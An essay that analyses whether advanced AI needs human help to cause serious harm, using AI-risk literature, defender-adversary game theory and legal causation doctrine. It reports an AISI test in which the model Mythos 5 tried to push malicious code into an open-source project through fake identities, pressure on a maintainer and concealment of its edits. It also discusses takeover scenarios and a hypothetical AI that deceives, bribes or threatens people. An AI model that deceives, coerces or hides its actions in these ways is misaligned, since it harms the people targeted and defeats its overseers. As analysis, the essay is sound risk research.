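# Whether advanced AI needs human participation to cause harm

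## What it means for an AI's harm to need people

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether an advanced AI could do serious harm without human help. Some hold that software cannot repair a power station, dig or drive, so it can cause large-scale harm only if people carry out its plans, keep its machines running or allow it to continue. Others reply that an AI could act without those people, or could get their help by paying, deceiving, persuading or leading them. Safety planning depends partly on who is right, because if serious harm always requires human participation, people's refusal is itself a safeguard.

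In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, sought a solution on the live internet. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve the change. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

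About a week later Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. The online publication DH Insights grouped this with other recent breaches as "machines attacking machines", in contrast to the AISI case, where the agent set out to manipulate people.

Mythos 5 needed an *intermediary*, a person whose own act comes between what the AI does and the harm. Meta's model, as DH Insights describes it, did not need one. But people built both models, connected them to networks and kept the computers on. *Human participation* means anything people do, or knowingly fail to do, that the harm depends on, so it includes this work as well as an intermediary's act. The question is which kinds of participation serious harm from AI depends on, and whether people can withhold them.

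### Agents, misuse, misalignment and takeover

Both models were working as *AI agents*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines AI agents as systems that can use tools, act on their surroundings and delegate tasks to other agents in pursuit of goals, "with little to no human oversight". A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense.

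*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes by using an AI. *Misalignment* is an AI's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) similarly defines an aligned system narrowly, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. The glossary definition of misalignment is broader and covers conflict with human intentions, values or norms, including those of society as a whole.

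The AISI case shows why the wording matters. AISI's staff told the agent to solve the challenge, and it pursued that aim with great persistence. Nobody told it whether it could deceive people; AISI writes that the need for an instruction against deception had not been clear with alignment-trained models. The agent did as it was told in pursuing its final aim, but it also aimed to get malicious code past a maintainer, which no developer or user intended. The incident is therefore better classed as misalignment than as misuse.

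In an *AI takeover*, AI systems would seize enough power that people could no longer decide their own future. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast this with a catastrophe in which a few people use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. The two might feel much the same to the people subjected to them, but only a takeover could happen without humans directing the AI.

### Five ways people take part

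*Building and deploying* means training a model and running it with particular tools and limits. Anthropic built Mythos 5. AISI then switched off Anthropic's filters against hacking and ran the model with open internet access to measure the most it could do.

*Directing* means supplying the aim or the plan. A person can direct a task without directing the harmful part of it. For example, AISI's staff directed the exercise, but nobody directed the attack on the open-source project.

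*Carrying out* means performing an act that is part of how the harm happens, such as approving code or mixing chemicals. The arrangement can look ordinary. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described RentAHuman, a startup that connects agents with people who will do physical jobs for them, and that had more than 11,000 job ads on its site. One agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid a person to deliver some. People who carry out an AI's plan can know a great deal about it or next to nothing. The person who delivered the beer presumably understood the whole job, but if the trick on the maintainer had worked, the maintainer would have approved the code without understanding what it was for.

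*Maintaining* means keeping the AI's machines running, which takes electricity, repairs, replacement chips and all the industries behind them. The people who do this are probably the largest group and the least visible. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argue over how large the group is. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though she says she doesn't know the number and would like someone to work it out. Most of those people might not know what any particular system was doing.

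*Permitting* means knowingly leaving an AI able to do something that one could stop. AISI permitted at least the risk of an attack. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The unsanctioned actions ran from 25 to 28 July, but AISI's security team noticed only on the 28th, when it saw data leaving through an anonymity network. Until then the staff were not permitting an attack, because they did not know of one. Once they knew, they shut down every run within an hour.

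### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A contribution is *necessary* for a harm if the harm could not have happened without it. It is *sufficient* if the harm follows from it whatever else people do. It is *contributing* if it helped cause the harm, although the harm might have happened another way.

The maintainer's approval was necessary for the malicious code to enter that project by the route the agent had chosen, but not for the code to run somewhere. The agent also sent files directly to people and tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up and execute them. Approval would not have been sufficient for harm either, because somebody's computer would still have had to run the code.

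Given these distinctions, the fact that people built every AI, which comes up early in most arguments on the subject, is true but doesn't settle the question. Building is a necessary cause of everything an AI does, useful or harmful, so it doesn't help tell a dangerous system from a safe one. It is also already done by the time any harm begins. A bank robber's parents were necessary for the robbery in the same way, but that doesn't mean the robber needed their consent. The dispute turns on participation that is still to come when the harm begins, because people can refuse only what they have not yet done.

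"Needs people" can also mean either needing some people or needing specific people. An agent that needs one careless maintainer, and can try many projects, doesn't depend on any particular person, so each refusal ends only one attempt. The agent in AISI's test considered adopting a new identity and continuing. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers to keep its chips supplied is in a much weaker position, since it could not easily replace them if they stopped. In the debate with Lee, Cotra argues that once an AI could get by on thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes a serious takeover concern.

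### Four kinds of harm

How much help an AI would need, and for how long, depends on what it is doing.

A data breach needs the least human participation. People must have deployed the model with a network connection, and the data centre has to stay powered during the attack, which may last only days, but no one has to carry out any part of the attack.

To cause mass casualties, an AI would need something physical, such as a weapon or a pathogen, and therefore either a person with the right access, whose help might be brief, or a machine it can operate. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, discusses an analysis of such scenarios by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The nuclear routes that RAND took seriously included deceiving people with authority to use the weapons and gaining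 unauthorised control of the weapons systems. Both could have the same outcome, but only the first needs a human intermediary.

A takeover has to last, so it involves a different kind of human help from a mass-casualty attack. In a January 2026 essay on AI milestones, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. People would still participate, perhaps on a huge scale, but they would have lost most of their power to stop. A takeover might also involve far fewer deaths than a mass-casualty attack. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's population of nine million.

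Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND work, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease with 99.99 per cent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, including the ability to persuade people to help and the ability to carry on without them. Cotra describes the second condition as *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough machines and industry to maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. An AI could therefore rely heavily on people's help at first, but would have to stop needing it before wiping them out. That transition might be long, since, as the Observatory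 notes, an AI already in control could take as much time as it liked.

### The dependence argument

The case for thinking that an AI needs people can now be put in four lines.

1. Serious harm requires physical action, or long upkeep of the machines that an AI runs on.
2. For physical action and upkeep, an AI depends on people.
3. Enough people will refuse once they see the harm.
4. So an AI can do serious harm only if people choose to take part.

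"Serious harm" has to mean the same harm in every line of the argument. Someone who accepts line 1 with extinction in mind can't then apply line 4 to a data breach. Line 3 covers only people who see the harm, so the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that enough people will find out while their refusal can still make a difference.

The premises have different defenders, and some of them would accept one line and reject another.

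Vermeer supports the physical half of premise 1 for extinction, which he holds would require an AI to gain control of key physical systems such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory disputes the premise for takeover. It thinks an AI might manipulate beliefs through hacked media so thoroughly that people would not resist.

Lee defends premise 2 most firmly. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and suspects that some last fraction of each job will need a person on site for a long time. Cotra agrees that the premise holds today but doubts that it will hold in the near future, because she thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AI that surpassed people in virtually all cognitive work would probably use humans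 or remote-controlled machines such as drones until it had its own robots.

The best support for premise 3 is Patel's (2026) argument, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate, and that cleverness alone is not enough. Asked to imagine people wearing earpieces and doing whatever an AI tells them, Lee says he does not think they would put up with it. The Observatory answers that an AI might rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the people it needed.

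Holden Karnofsky rejects the conclusion for a different reason. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. If so, an AI could get much of the cooperation it needs from other AIs, and human refusal would matter less.

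## Passive hazards, tools, strategic agents and leaders

The dependence argument depends on people refusing to take part once they see the harm, but how much a refusal achieves varies with what they are trying to stop. A sea wall holds back water that cannot search for an open gate. A burglar who finds the front door locked may try the back, and one who expected the lock may have befriended the cleaner a month earlier. People who argue about whether an AI needs human help often picture the AI differently, some as a passive hazard like the sea, others as a strategic agent like the burglar or a tool like the burglar's crowbar.

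Four roles cover most cases. A *passive hazard* is a source of harm that does not adapt to what people do about it. A *tool* is a system directed by a person, who supplies the strategy. A *strategic agent* pursues an outcome, predicts how others will respond and changes its plan accordingly. A *leader* is an agent whose directions others follow, so that their separate acts serve one plan.

These definitions don't require consciousness or malice. "Pursuing an outcome" means only that a system keeps adjusting its behaviour in ways that bring the outcome nearer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a thing as a rational agent whenever doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, and reliable prediction is usually enough for someone trying to prevent harm. The same model can also change roles, acting as a tool while an engineer approves each step and as a strategic agent later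 that day, when it runs alone.

### How to tell the roles apart

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world. A burglar fits this definition because he would stop picking locks if that no longer opened doors. Flood water is a passive hazard because it would run downhill whether the low ground led to a town or an empty field. Blocking something's route and seeing whether it finds another can also help tell an agent from a passive hazard, but the result has to be read with this definition in mind, because flood water also flows around a sandbag.

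When a tool fails, its user has to find another way to reach the goal, as a burglar does when he fetches a drill because his crowbar didn't work. The boundary between a tool and a strategic agent therefore depends on who works out what to do next, and it is a matter of degree. A coding assistant that corrects its own error before reporting back has worked out a small step by itself, though a person still chose the goal.

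A strategic system does more than work around obstacles. It also predicts how people will respond and chooses its actions based on those predictions. A thermostat compensates for an open window by turning up the heating, but it can't detect that a person opened it. Concealment is good evidence of strategy, because hiding something makes sense only if someone might look. When Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after a public challenge to its code, the edits did nothing to make the code run and could help only by changing what people believed.

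A leader's followers act because it directed them, and they would have acted differently if its directions had been different. Two people who open their umbrellas at the same moment are responding to the rain, and neither is following the other. This test is too weak by itself, because anyone who pays for a delivery can get one person to do one thing. It also matters whether the group stays together after a setback. Hired workers may leave when the money stops or the plan fails, while a leader's followers come back and accept a revised plan. The agent that paid somebody to bring beer to a convention directed a person successfully, but it had no group to keep together.

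### Five cases

An asteroid is a passive hazard, which is the easy case. If engineers deflect it, it stays on its new course, and its path doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a list of weaknesses that its author wrote. The copies run through that list in the same way whether or not it is working, so when an administrator patches one machine and the copies carry on to others, they are not adapting to the patch. Once administrators have closed every hole on the list, the worm can't spread further unless the author writes a new version. A released worm is therefore a passive hazard, and its author may be a strategic agent using it as a tool. Even with Stuxnet, a very sophisticated worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, people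 had chosen the target and worked out how to reach it. A worm that could write new attacks as the old ones failed would belong in a different category.

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post a person sees, are harder to classify. They exist to predict people's responses, and they are strategic about attention, switching to another sort of video when one stops holding it. But the responses they predict are usually limited to things like watching, clicking and leaving, which leaves them passive about regulation. If a parliament is about to restrict recommender systems, the company that owns one will certainly take that into account, but the system itself normally will not.

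A chess engine is a clearer example of a system that is strategic in one setting and a tool in another. It searches through its opponent's possible replies and changes its plan when one of them would spoil it, so within the game it is a strategic agent, and a far better one than any human player. But it is only a tool outside the game, where it cannot stop a losing opponent from unplugging it because it models nothing beyond the board. Calling a system strategic is therefore incomplete without specifying which outcome it pursues and which countermeasures it can foresee.

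A figurehead is like a king who reads speeches his ministers wrote and signs the laws they give him. Thousands of officials act on documents that carry his name, but if they would ignore an order he issued against his ministers' wishes, they are following the ministers, and the king is not a leader in the sense used here. He may still be hard to do without, because the law may require his signature and people may stay loyal to the crown after a defeat that would have ended any minister's career. A group can therefore survive a setback by staying united around someone who isn't leading it. An AI could be in the king's position, if managers presented their own decisions as the computer's, or in the ministers' position, if a human director signed whatever it drafted.

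### The people on the other side

The people affected by a harm also have roles. Someone asleep in the path of an undiscovered asteroid is merely *exposed*, because nothing they decide will change whether it lands. People are *players* when their choices can change the outcome, so anyone planning the harm has a reason to anticipate those choices. Combining the roles on the two sides gives four situations.

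| | People are merely exposed | People are players |
|---|---|---|
| **The source of harm does not adapt to them** | A faulty program miscalculates drug doses for patients who don't know that it exists | A worm spreads while administrators decide whether to shut down their networks |
| **The source of harm plans around people** | An agent picks the worst-defended of fifty firms and copies its customers' records, and the customers have no say in it | Mythos 5 uses fake identities to press a maintainer for approval, and the maintainer refuses |

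One event can put different people in different columns. In the theft of records, the customers are exposed while the firm's security staff are players, because the agent chose the firm based on how it expected the staff to act. The administrators facing the worm may also be playing against one another, since each may hope the others will accept the losses of shutting down first. This helps the worm, though the worm does nothing to exploit it.

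People can refuse to take part only if they find out what is happening in time. A system that plans around people therefore has a reason to hide it from them, so that they are exposed to the harm but can't refuse. The dependence argument assumes that people will find out in time. With a passive hazard, that depends on how good people are at noticing things, but with a strategic agent it also depends on how good the agent is at hiding them.

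Sometimes, though, the agent needs people to make a choice. Mythos 5 needed a maintainer to decide to approve its code, so it had to make approval look like the right decision. An agent in that position depends on people's judgement while trying to corrupt it.

### A guard with two sites

A small calculation shows how much the difference between a hazard and an adversary can matter. Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites, A and B. A strike does no damage at the protected site and 100 units of damage at the other.

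If the threat is a passive hazard that hits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the guard should stand at A. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. Standing at B would raise it to 90.

If an adversary who can see the guard replaces the hazard, guarding A leads the adversary to strike B, and the loss is 100. Moving the guard to B doesn't help, because the adversary switches to A. The fact that nine in ten past strikes fell on A makes no difference, because nobody was guarding A then.

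The guard can lower the expected loss by choosing between A and B at random. Suppose the guard stands at A with probability *p*, and the adversary knows *p* but cannot see where the guard is on the day. Striking A then gives an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*), and striking B gives 100 × *p*. The adversary chooses the larger, so the guard minimizes the larger by making the two equal. This happens at *p* = 0.5, where the expected loss is 50.

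| Guard's policy | Expected loss from the hazard | Expected loss from the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 10 | 100 |
| Always at B | 90 | 100 |
| Secret coin toss | 50 | 50 |

A guard who treats an adversary as a hazard loses 100 when they could have lost only 50, and a guard who treats a hazard as an adversary loses 50 when they could have lost only 10. So it would be wrong to assume the worst about every AI system just to be safe. The adversary doesn't strictly need to see the guard, because if it can work out that a sensible guard will go to A, it will strike B. This is why the ability to predict people matters so much in telling the roles apart.

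### When the threat reads the risk assessment

Terrorism specialists had this argument well before AI agents existed. The US Department of Homeland Security promoted probabilistic risk assessment, which estimated terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and the damage it would do. The method grew out of work on nuclear reactor accidents. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that it suits earthquakes and tornadoes but not attackers, who can observe the defences and take the defender's estimates into account.

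In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and carries out the middle one. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might try whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens whichever one it is, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

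Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker must choose between two ports. Both sides initially believe that an attack on port A has a 30 per cent chance of success and an attack on port B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. Since B looks like the better target, a defender using a conventional analysis expects an attack on B and spends the whole budget there.

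But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case he strikes B. Otherwise he attacks A, with a 30 per cent chance of success. Defending B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while defending both lightly saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker can learn nothing useful beforehand, concentrating on B is better, saving 540,000 lives against 480,000. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker will be able to find out, which the defender may not know.

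An attacker can also wait. Someone who acts only when the odds are very good will succeed more often than an impatient attacker with the same skills facing the same defences, so the probability that an attack succeeds depends partly on the attacker's patience. The same would be true of an AI that held back until it expected to win, and a long period without attacks would then be weak evidence of safety.

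Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox invent a history in which 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B attacks did, so type A looks like the weak point. But the attackers had used mostly elite teams for type A and almost entirely ordinary ones for type B. Elite teams succeeded in 50 per cent of their type A attacks and 91 per cent of their type B attacks, while ordinary teams succeeded in 5 and 10 per cent. Both kinds of team were about twice as likely to succeed with type B, so a defender who strengthened defences against type A would push attackers towards the option that suited them better. A list of AI incidents can mislead in the same way about which kinds of attack work, because it reflects which systems people happened to run on which tasks.

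These are toy examples with made-up numbers, as their inventors acknowledge. Ezell, one of the analysts whose defence of the method had prompted the article, replied that the article merely repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that he had not refuted any of their technical points. They also rejected the natural compromise of asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know. They write that this may be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

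They advise defenders to stop guessing where an attacker will strike and to spend money where it does most to keep essential systems working after any attack. They add that an intelligent adversary, unlike an earthquake, can be deterred. Convincing evidence of good defences can persuade an attacker that an attack isn't worth trying. If an AI can predict that people will refuse to cooperate and raise the alarm, their willingness to refuse might protect them without their having to act on it. Deterrence works only if the AI has something to lose by failing, and an agent that can discard one fake identity and make another may have very little to lose.

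### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a widely used answer to the question of how strategic an AI would have to be before it threatened people in general, and not just one firm or one software project. The report focuses on systems that meet three conditions.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Such tasks include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not be better than people at everything.

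*Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system can meet this condition without a separate planning program. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, notes in its summary of the report that human thinking would count, although it is probably not just a planning algorithm.

*Strategic awareness* means that the models a system uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment. The chess engine plans very well but lacks strategic awareness, because its model doesn't represent having power over the computer it runs on.

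Carlsmith argues that because power is useful for almost any objective, a system that plans, and that understands how power would help its plans, has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that aim. He contrasts the harm such a system could do with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but "remains passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to defeat the people cleaning it up, as the agents that worry him would. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. He describes such estimates as subjective and unstable, and warns that some of his concepts are less precise than he would like.

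Carlsmith's conditions are stricter than this report's definition of a strategic agent. Mythos 5 planned, and it understood that a maintainer's approval was worth having, which shows a little strategic awareness. The incident doesn't establish that it had even a roughly accurate picture of what power over people in general would bring. An agent can therefore be strategic enough to get around one person while falling well short of Carlsmith's threshold.

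Leadership isn't one of the conditions, but persuasion, a related ability, is on the list of powerful capabilities. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups, such as countries and companies, rather than unaided individuals, and that non-human agents could form groups too. He also admits that the importance of groups is one way the comparison between clever humans and clever machines might mislead, because culture and technology may explain human dominance of the planet more than individual intelligence does.

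### The view that AI is only a tool

Some scholars would object to this exercise because they think AI systems are tools and should not be called agents. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) criticizes the historian Yuval Harari for saying on television that AI is an agent, not a tool, and could take power away from us. She distinguishes between describing AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and puts Harari's remark in the first group. She argues that describing AI as a competitor takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or really to whoever designs and controls them, and that describing it as a collaborator treats people and software as the same kind of thing. She prefers to describe AI as an advanced tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes.

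Her argument rests on a demanding idea of agency. She writes that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates itself and reflects on itself, and that machines cannot currently do this. Even if she is right, the guard with two sites still loses 100 when an opponent that cannot reflect on itself detects where the guard is standing and strikes the other site. Agency in her sense matters a great deal for deciding who deserves blame or respect, and legal responsibility depends partly on it, but it doesn't settle whether a system will find another route when someone blocks the first.

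The essay also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't mean every AI system is under such control, and there would be little need to insist on control if it were guaranteed. AISI's staff certainly meant Mythos 5 to be an instrument for measuring hacking ability, but that intention didn't guarantee their control over it.

Bryson and Kime defend an older and more sweeping version of the view in *Just an Artifact*. They hold that fear of robots conquering the world is exaggerated, and that the real threats from AI are no different in kind from those of other things people make, such as factories, advertising and weapons. This still seems right for much of AI. A system that wrongly refuses people loans does the same kind of harm as a badly designed form, only faster. But a factory's managers might respond to an inspection by altering its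 records, which the factory itself can't do. Once an AI system can do that part of the managers' work, it has to be compared with the factory and its managers together.

The tool view is strongest as a warning that people who describe an AI as a scheming rival may stop asking which company built it, who connected it to the network and who profits. Margaryan also recalls that J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work, conceded that the humans might end up serving the machines more than the machines served them. So even on the tool view, people can take part in a process without really directing it.

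### When a person supplies the strategy

Even if AI systems remain tools, Carlsmith's three conditions might still be met together, because the AI need not meet all of them itself. It could supply the advanced capability while a person supplied the planning and strategic awareness.

The argument adapts a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the original, the AI works out for itself that it needs to take control. In the adapted version, the AI is brilliant at production but has no grasp of strategy, and an ambitious person uses it to gain power. That person plans each step, makes the decisions that require judgement, hides the project and expands it as it succeeds. Everyone else still ends up powerless or dead, as in the original.

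In a less fanciful version, a state intelligence agency has an AI that is extraordinarily good at hacking and influencing people but never sets its own goals. The agency's staff tell it which governments to infiltrate, and they decide when to act, when to lie low and how to respond to each countermeasure. This is misuse on a very large scale, and in the terms used here the AI is a tool throughout.

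People who make this argument think such a catastrophe could come sooner than one caused by an independent AI, because AI may become very good at carrying out tasks well before it can reliably plan strategy. A long gap between the two looked more plausible in 2025 than it does now. An AI that researches the people in its way and invents characters to win them over is already doing some strategic planning. The gap may still be wide for plans that take years, but it is no longer safe to assume that a highly capable system will wait for a person to think of the next step.

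One objection is that if the person supplies the planning and the awareness, the person and the AI together meet all three conditions and form one strategic agent. The argument has then only moved the boundary of the agent Carlsmith was already worried about. This is correct from the guard's position, because the loss is 100 whether the adversary observes through the software or through the person using it.

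The reply is that the pair is strategic, but where the strategy comes from still matters for three practical reasons. First, police, courts, treaties and limits on access can restrain people who would misuse an AI to some extent, while preventing an AI from developing unwanted aims of its own is an unsolved technical problem. Second, a person and an AI have to communicate, which leaves instructions and payments that an investigator might find, whereas an AI's planning may be hidden inside it. Third, a person can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to AIs that direct themselves.

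The point about communication is the weakest of these, since intelligence agencies are good at hiding their messages and an AI working through outside services also leaves traces. A person's limited attention is a real constraint, but it matters less as the person hands more of the planning to the AI. At some point the person stops using the AI as a tool and merely allows it to keep acting as an agent.

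The dispute with Carlsmith himself is smaller than it first appears. He says he is examining one worry among many. He also counts organisations made up mainly of people, such as nations and corporations, as human agents, and adds that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless. An intelligence agency with an obedient AI would presumably count as a human agent under his definition.

The agency's case is a bigger problem for anyone reassured by the dependence argument. The argument's conclusion is true in this case, because the AI does no harm unless people choose to take part. But the people whose choice matters most are the few directing the AI, and they want the harm. Other people's refusal matters only to the extent that the plan still needs their work.

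## Who has caused the harm when a person carried it out

If the maintainer had approved Mythos 5's code, a human decision would have come between the agent and any resulting harm. Many people would then say that the maintainer, not the software, did the harm. Lawyers have dealt for centuries with cases in which one person gets another to do harm. They ask separately whether an act helped to cause the harm and whether anyone deserves blame for it.

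### When a later choice breaks the chain

Lawyers in English-speaking countries usually assess causation in two stages. First they ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act, which tests whether the act was a necessary cause. Too many acts pass this test, so they then ask which of them should count towards legal responsibility.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the best-known principle for the second stage in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it to do harm. If the second acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, the first is normally not responsible for the result, unless the two were acting together. For example, if a burglar breaks into a house using a ladder that someone left in the garden, the burglar caused the loss, even though the ladder made the burglary easier.

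Lawyers call the second person's act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and say figuratively that it breaks the chain of causation. The legal philosopher John Gardner points out, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, that the earlier act still contributed to the outcome. The new act only stops courts from tracing responsibility back to the earlier one.

The House of Lords endorsed the principle in Kennedy (No 2), in which a man supplied heroin to another, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the death, because an informed adult of sound mind had decided to inject. The principle seems to match how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the importance that Hart and Honoré gave to choice.

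Honoré gave a further reason for attributing a result especially to the person who carried out the act in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). A student who passes an exam owes something to parents, teachers and whoever paid the fees. But if they all shared equal credit for the pass, it would no longer be especially the student's achievement, and people would lose part of their sense of who they are. The same reasoning applies to failures and wrongs.

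The principle has four main exceptions. The first person can still be responsible if the second was *ignorant* of what they were doing, lacked *capacity* because of age or mental condition, or acted under *duress*, meaning serious threats. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended the principle in 1989, included these three exceptions in his account. The first person can also be responsible if they had a *duty to prevent* the later act. In the Dorset Yacht case of 1970, for example, young offenders in the charge of the British government damaged yachts, and the judges accepted that the government could be responsible for failing to control the offenders.

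Even with these exceptions, the principle fits some cases badly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, discusses the case of Wallace, who severely injured her former partner in an acid attack. Long afterwards, when doctors had ruled out any improvement, he chose euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. The trial judge ruled that Wallace had no murder charge to answer, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the charge to a jury, which did not convict her of murder.

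The article prefers the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that one person could cause another's voluntary act. For Feinberg, whose act it is depends on how strong a push the second person needed. The act is mostly their own if the slightest nudge would have been enough, but if only an extreme push could have moved them, it also belongs to the person who pushed, especially if that person intended it. Wallace's victim had clung to life through months of pain, so on this approach his choice did not break the chain of causation. The article adds that even a slight nudge is no excuse if the first person knowingly exploited a weakness.

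Another of the article's cases is that of Field, who secretly drugged a man for months to make him believe he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink heavily, hoping it would kill him. The drinking did kill him. The man knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal held that his decision was not an informed one because he didn't know that Field wanted him dead. The article criticises this reasoning as strained and would rely on the months of manipulation instead. An AI agent could similarly hide its aim from a maintainer who knows they are approving code. By the court's reasoning, the concealed aim might be enough to make the approval uninformed. On Feinberg's approach, one would also have to ask how much effort the agent had put into influencing the maintainer.

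### Innocent agents and accomplices

Criminal lawyers have two doctrines for a planner who leaves the physical work to someone else.

The first is *innocent agency*. An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime, and who lacks the knowledge or capacity to be guilty of it. In the old English case of Saunders and Archer, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child. In law the planner is the *principal*, the person who commits the crime, just as he would be if he had used a trap.

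The second is *accessory liability*, which covers a planner whose helper knows what is going on. An English statute of 1861 lets courts treat anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a crime as if they had committed it. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the accessory must have encouraged or assisted the crime, intended to do so, and known the facts that made it criminal. The encouragement can be small. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal said it would be enough for a husband to reply "oh goody" to someone who tells him they are going to kill his wife.

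A human mastermind gets very little legal protection from somebody else's choice to commit the crime. That choice makes him an accomplice rather than a principal, but he can still go to prison.

An AI can't be either, because the law doesn't treat it as a person or as capable of a guilty mind. The doctrines still help us think about what an AI has done, since they show how people judge the same conduct in a human.

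### Five people and one valve

Suppose an AI agent manages an old building and has developed a goal that requires a flooded cellar. Groundwater drains out of the cellar through a pipe with a hand-operated valve. If somebody closes the valve, half a metre of water will collect by morning and a few cardboard boxes will get wet. The AI can send messages and money, but it can't turn the valve.

| What happens | Is the AI's act still a cause? | Is the person to blame? | Did the AI need that person? |
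|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant:** the AI tells a caretaker that a routine test requires a closed valve | Yes | No | No, anyone with a key who trusts the message would do |
| **Careless:** the AI sends the same message, and the caretaker ignores a sign on the valve that warns of flooding | Yes | Partly, for ignoring the sign | No, but it needed somebody careless |
| **Paid and aware:** the AI tells a plumber exactly what will happen and offers him £200 | Yes in fact, though his choice may break the legal chain | Yes | No, anyone able and willing to do it for the money would do |
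| **Persuaded:** the AI convinces a neighbour that a flood would save some rare newts | Yes, and more clearly the harder it had to push | Yes, but less if the AI lied about the newts | Perhaps, if few people care that much about newts |
| **Threatened:** the AI says it will publish a tenant's private letters unless she closes the valve | Yes | Less than if she had acted freely | It needed someone it had a hold over |

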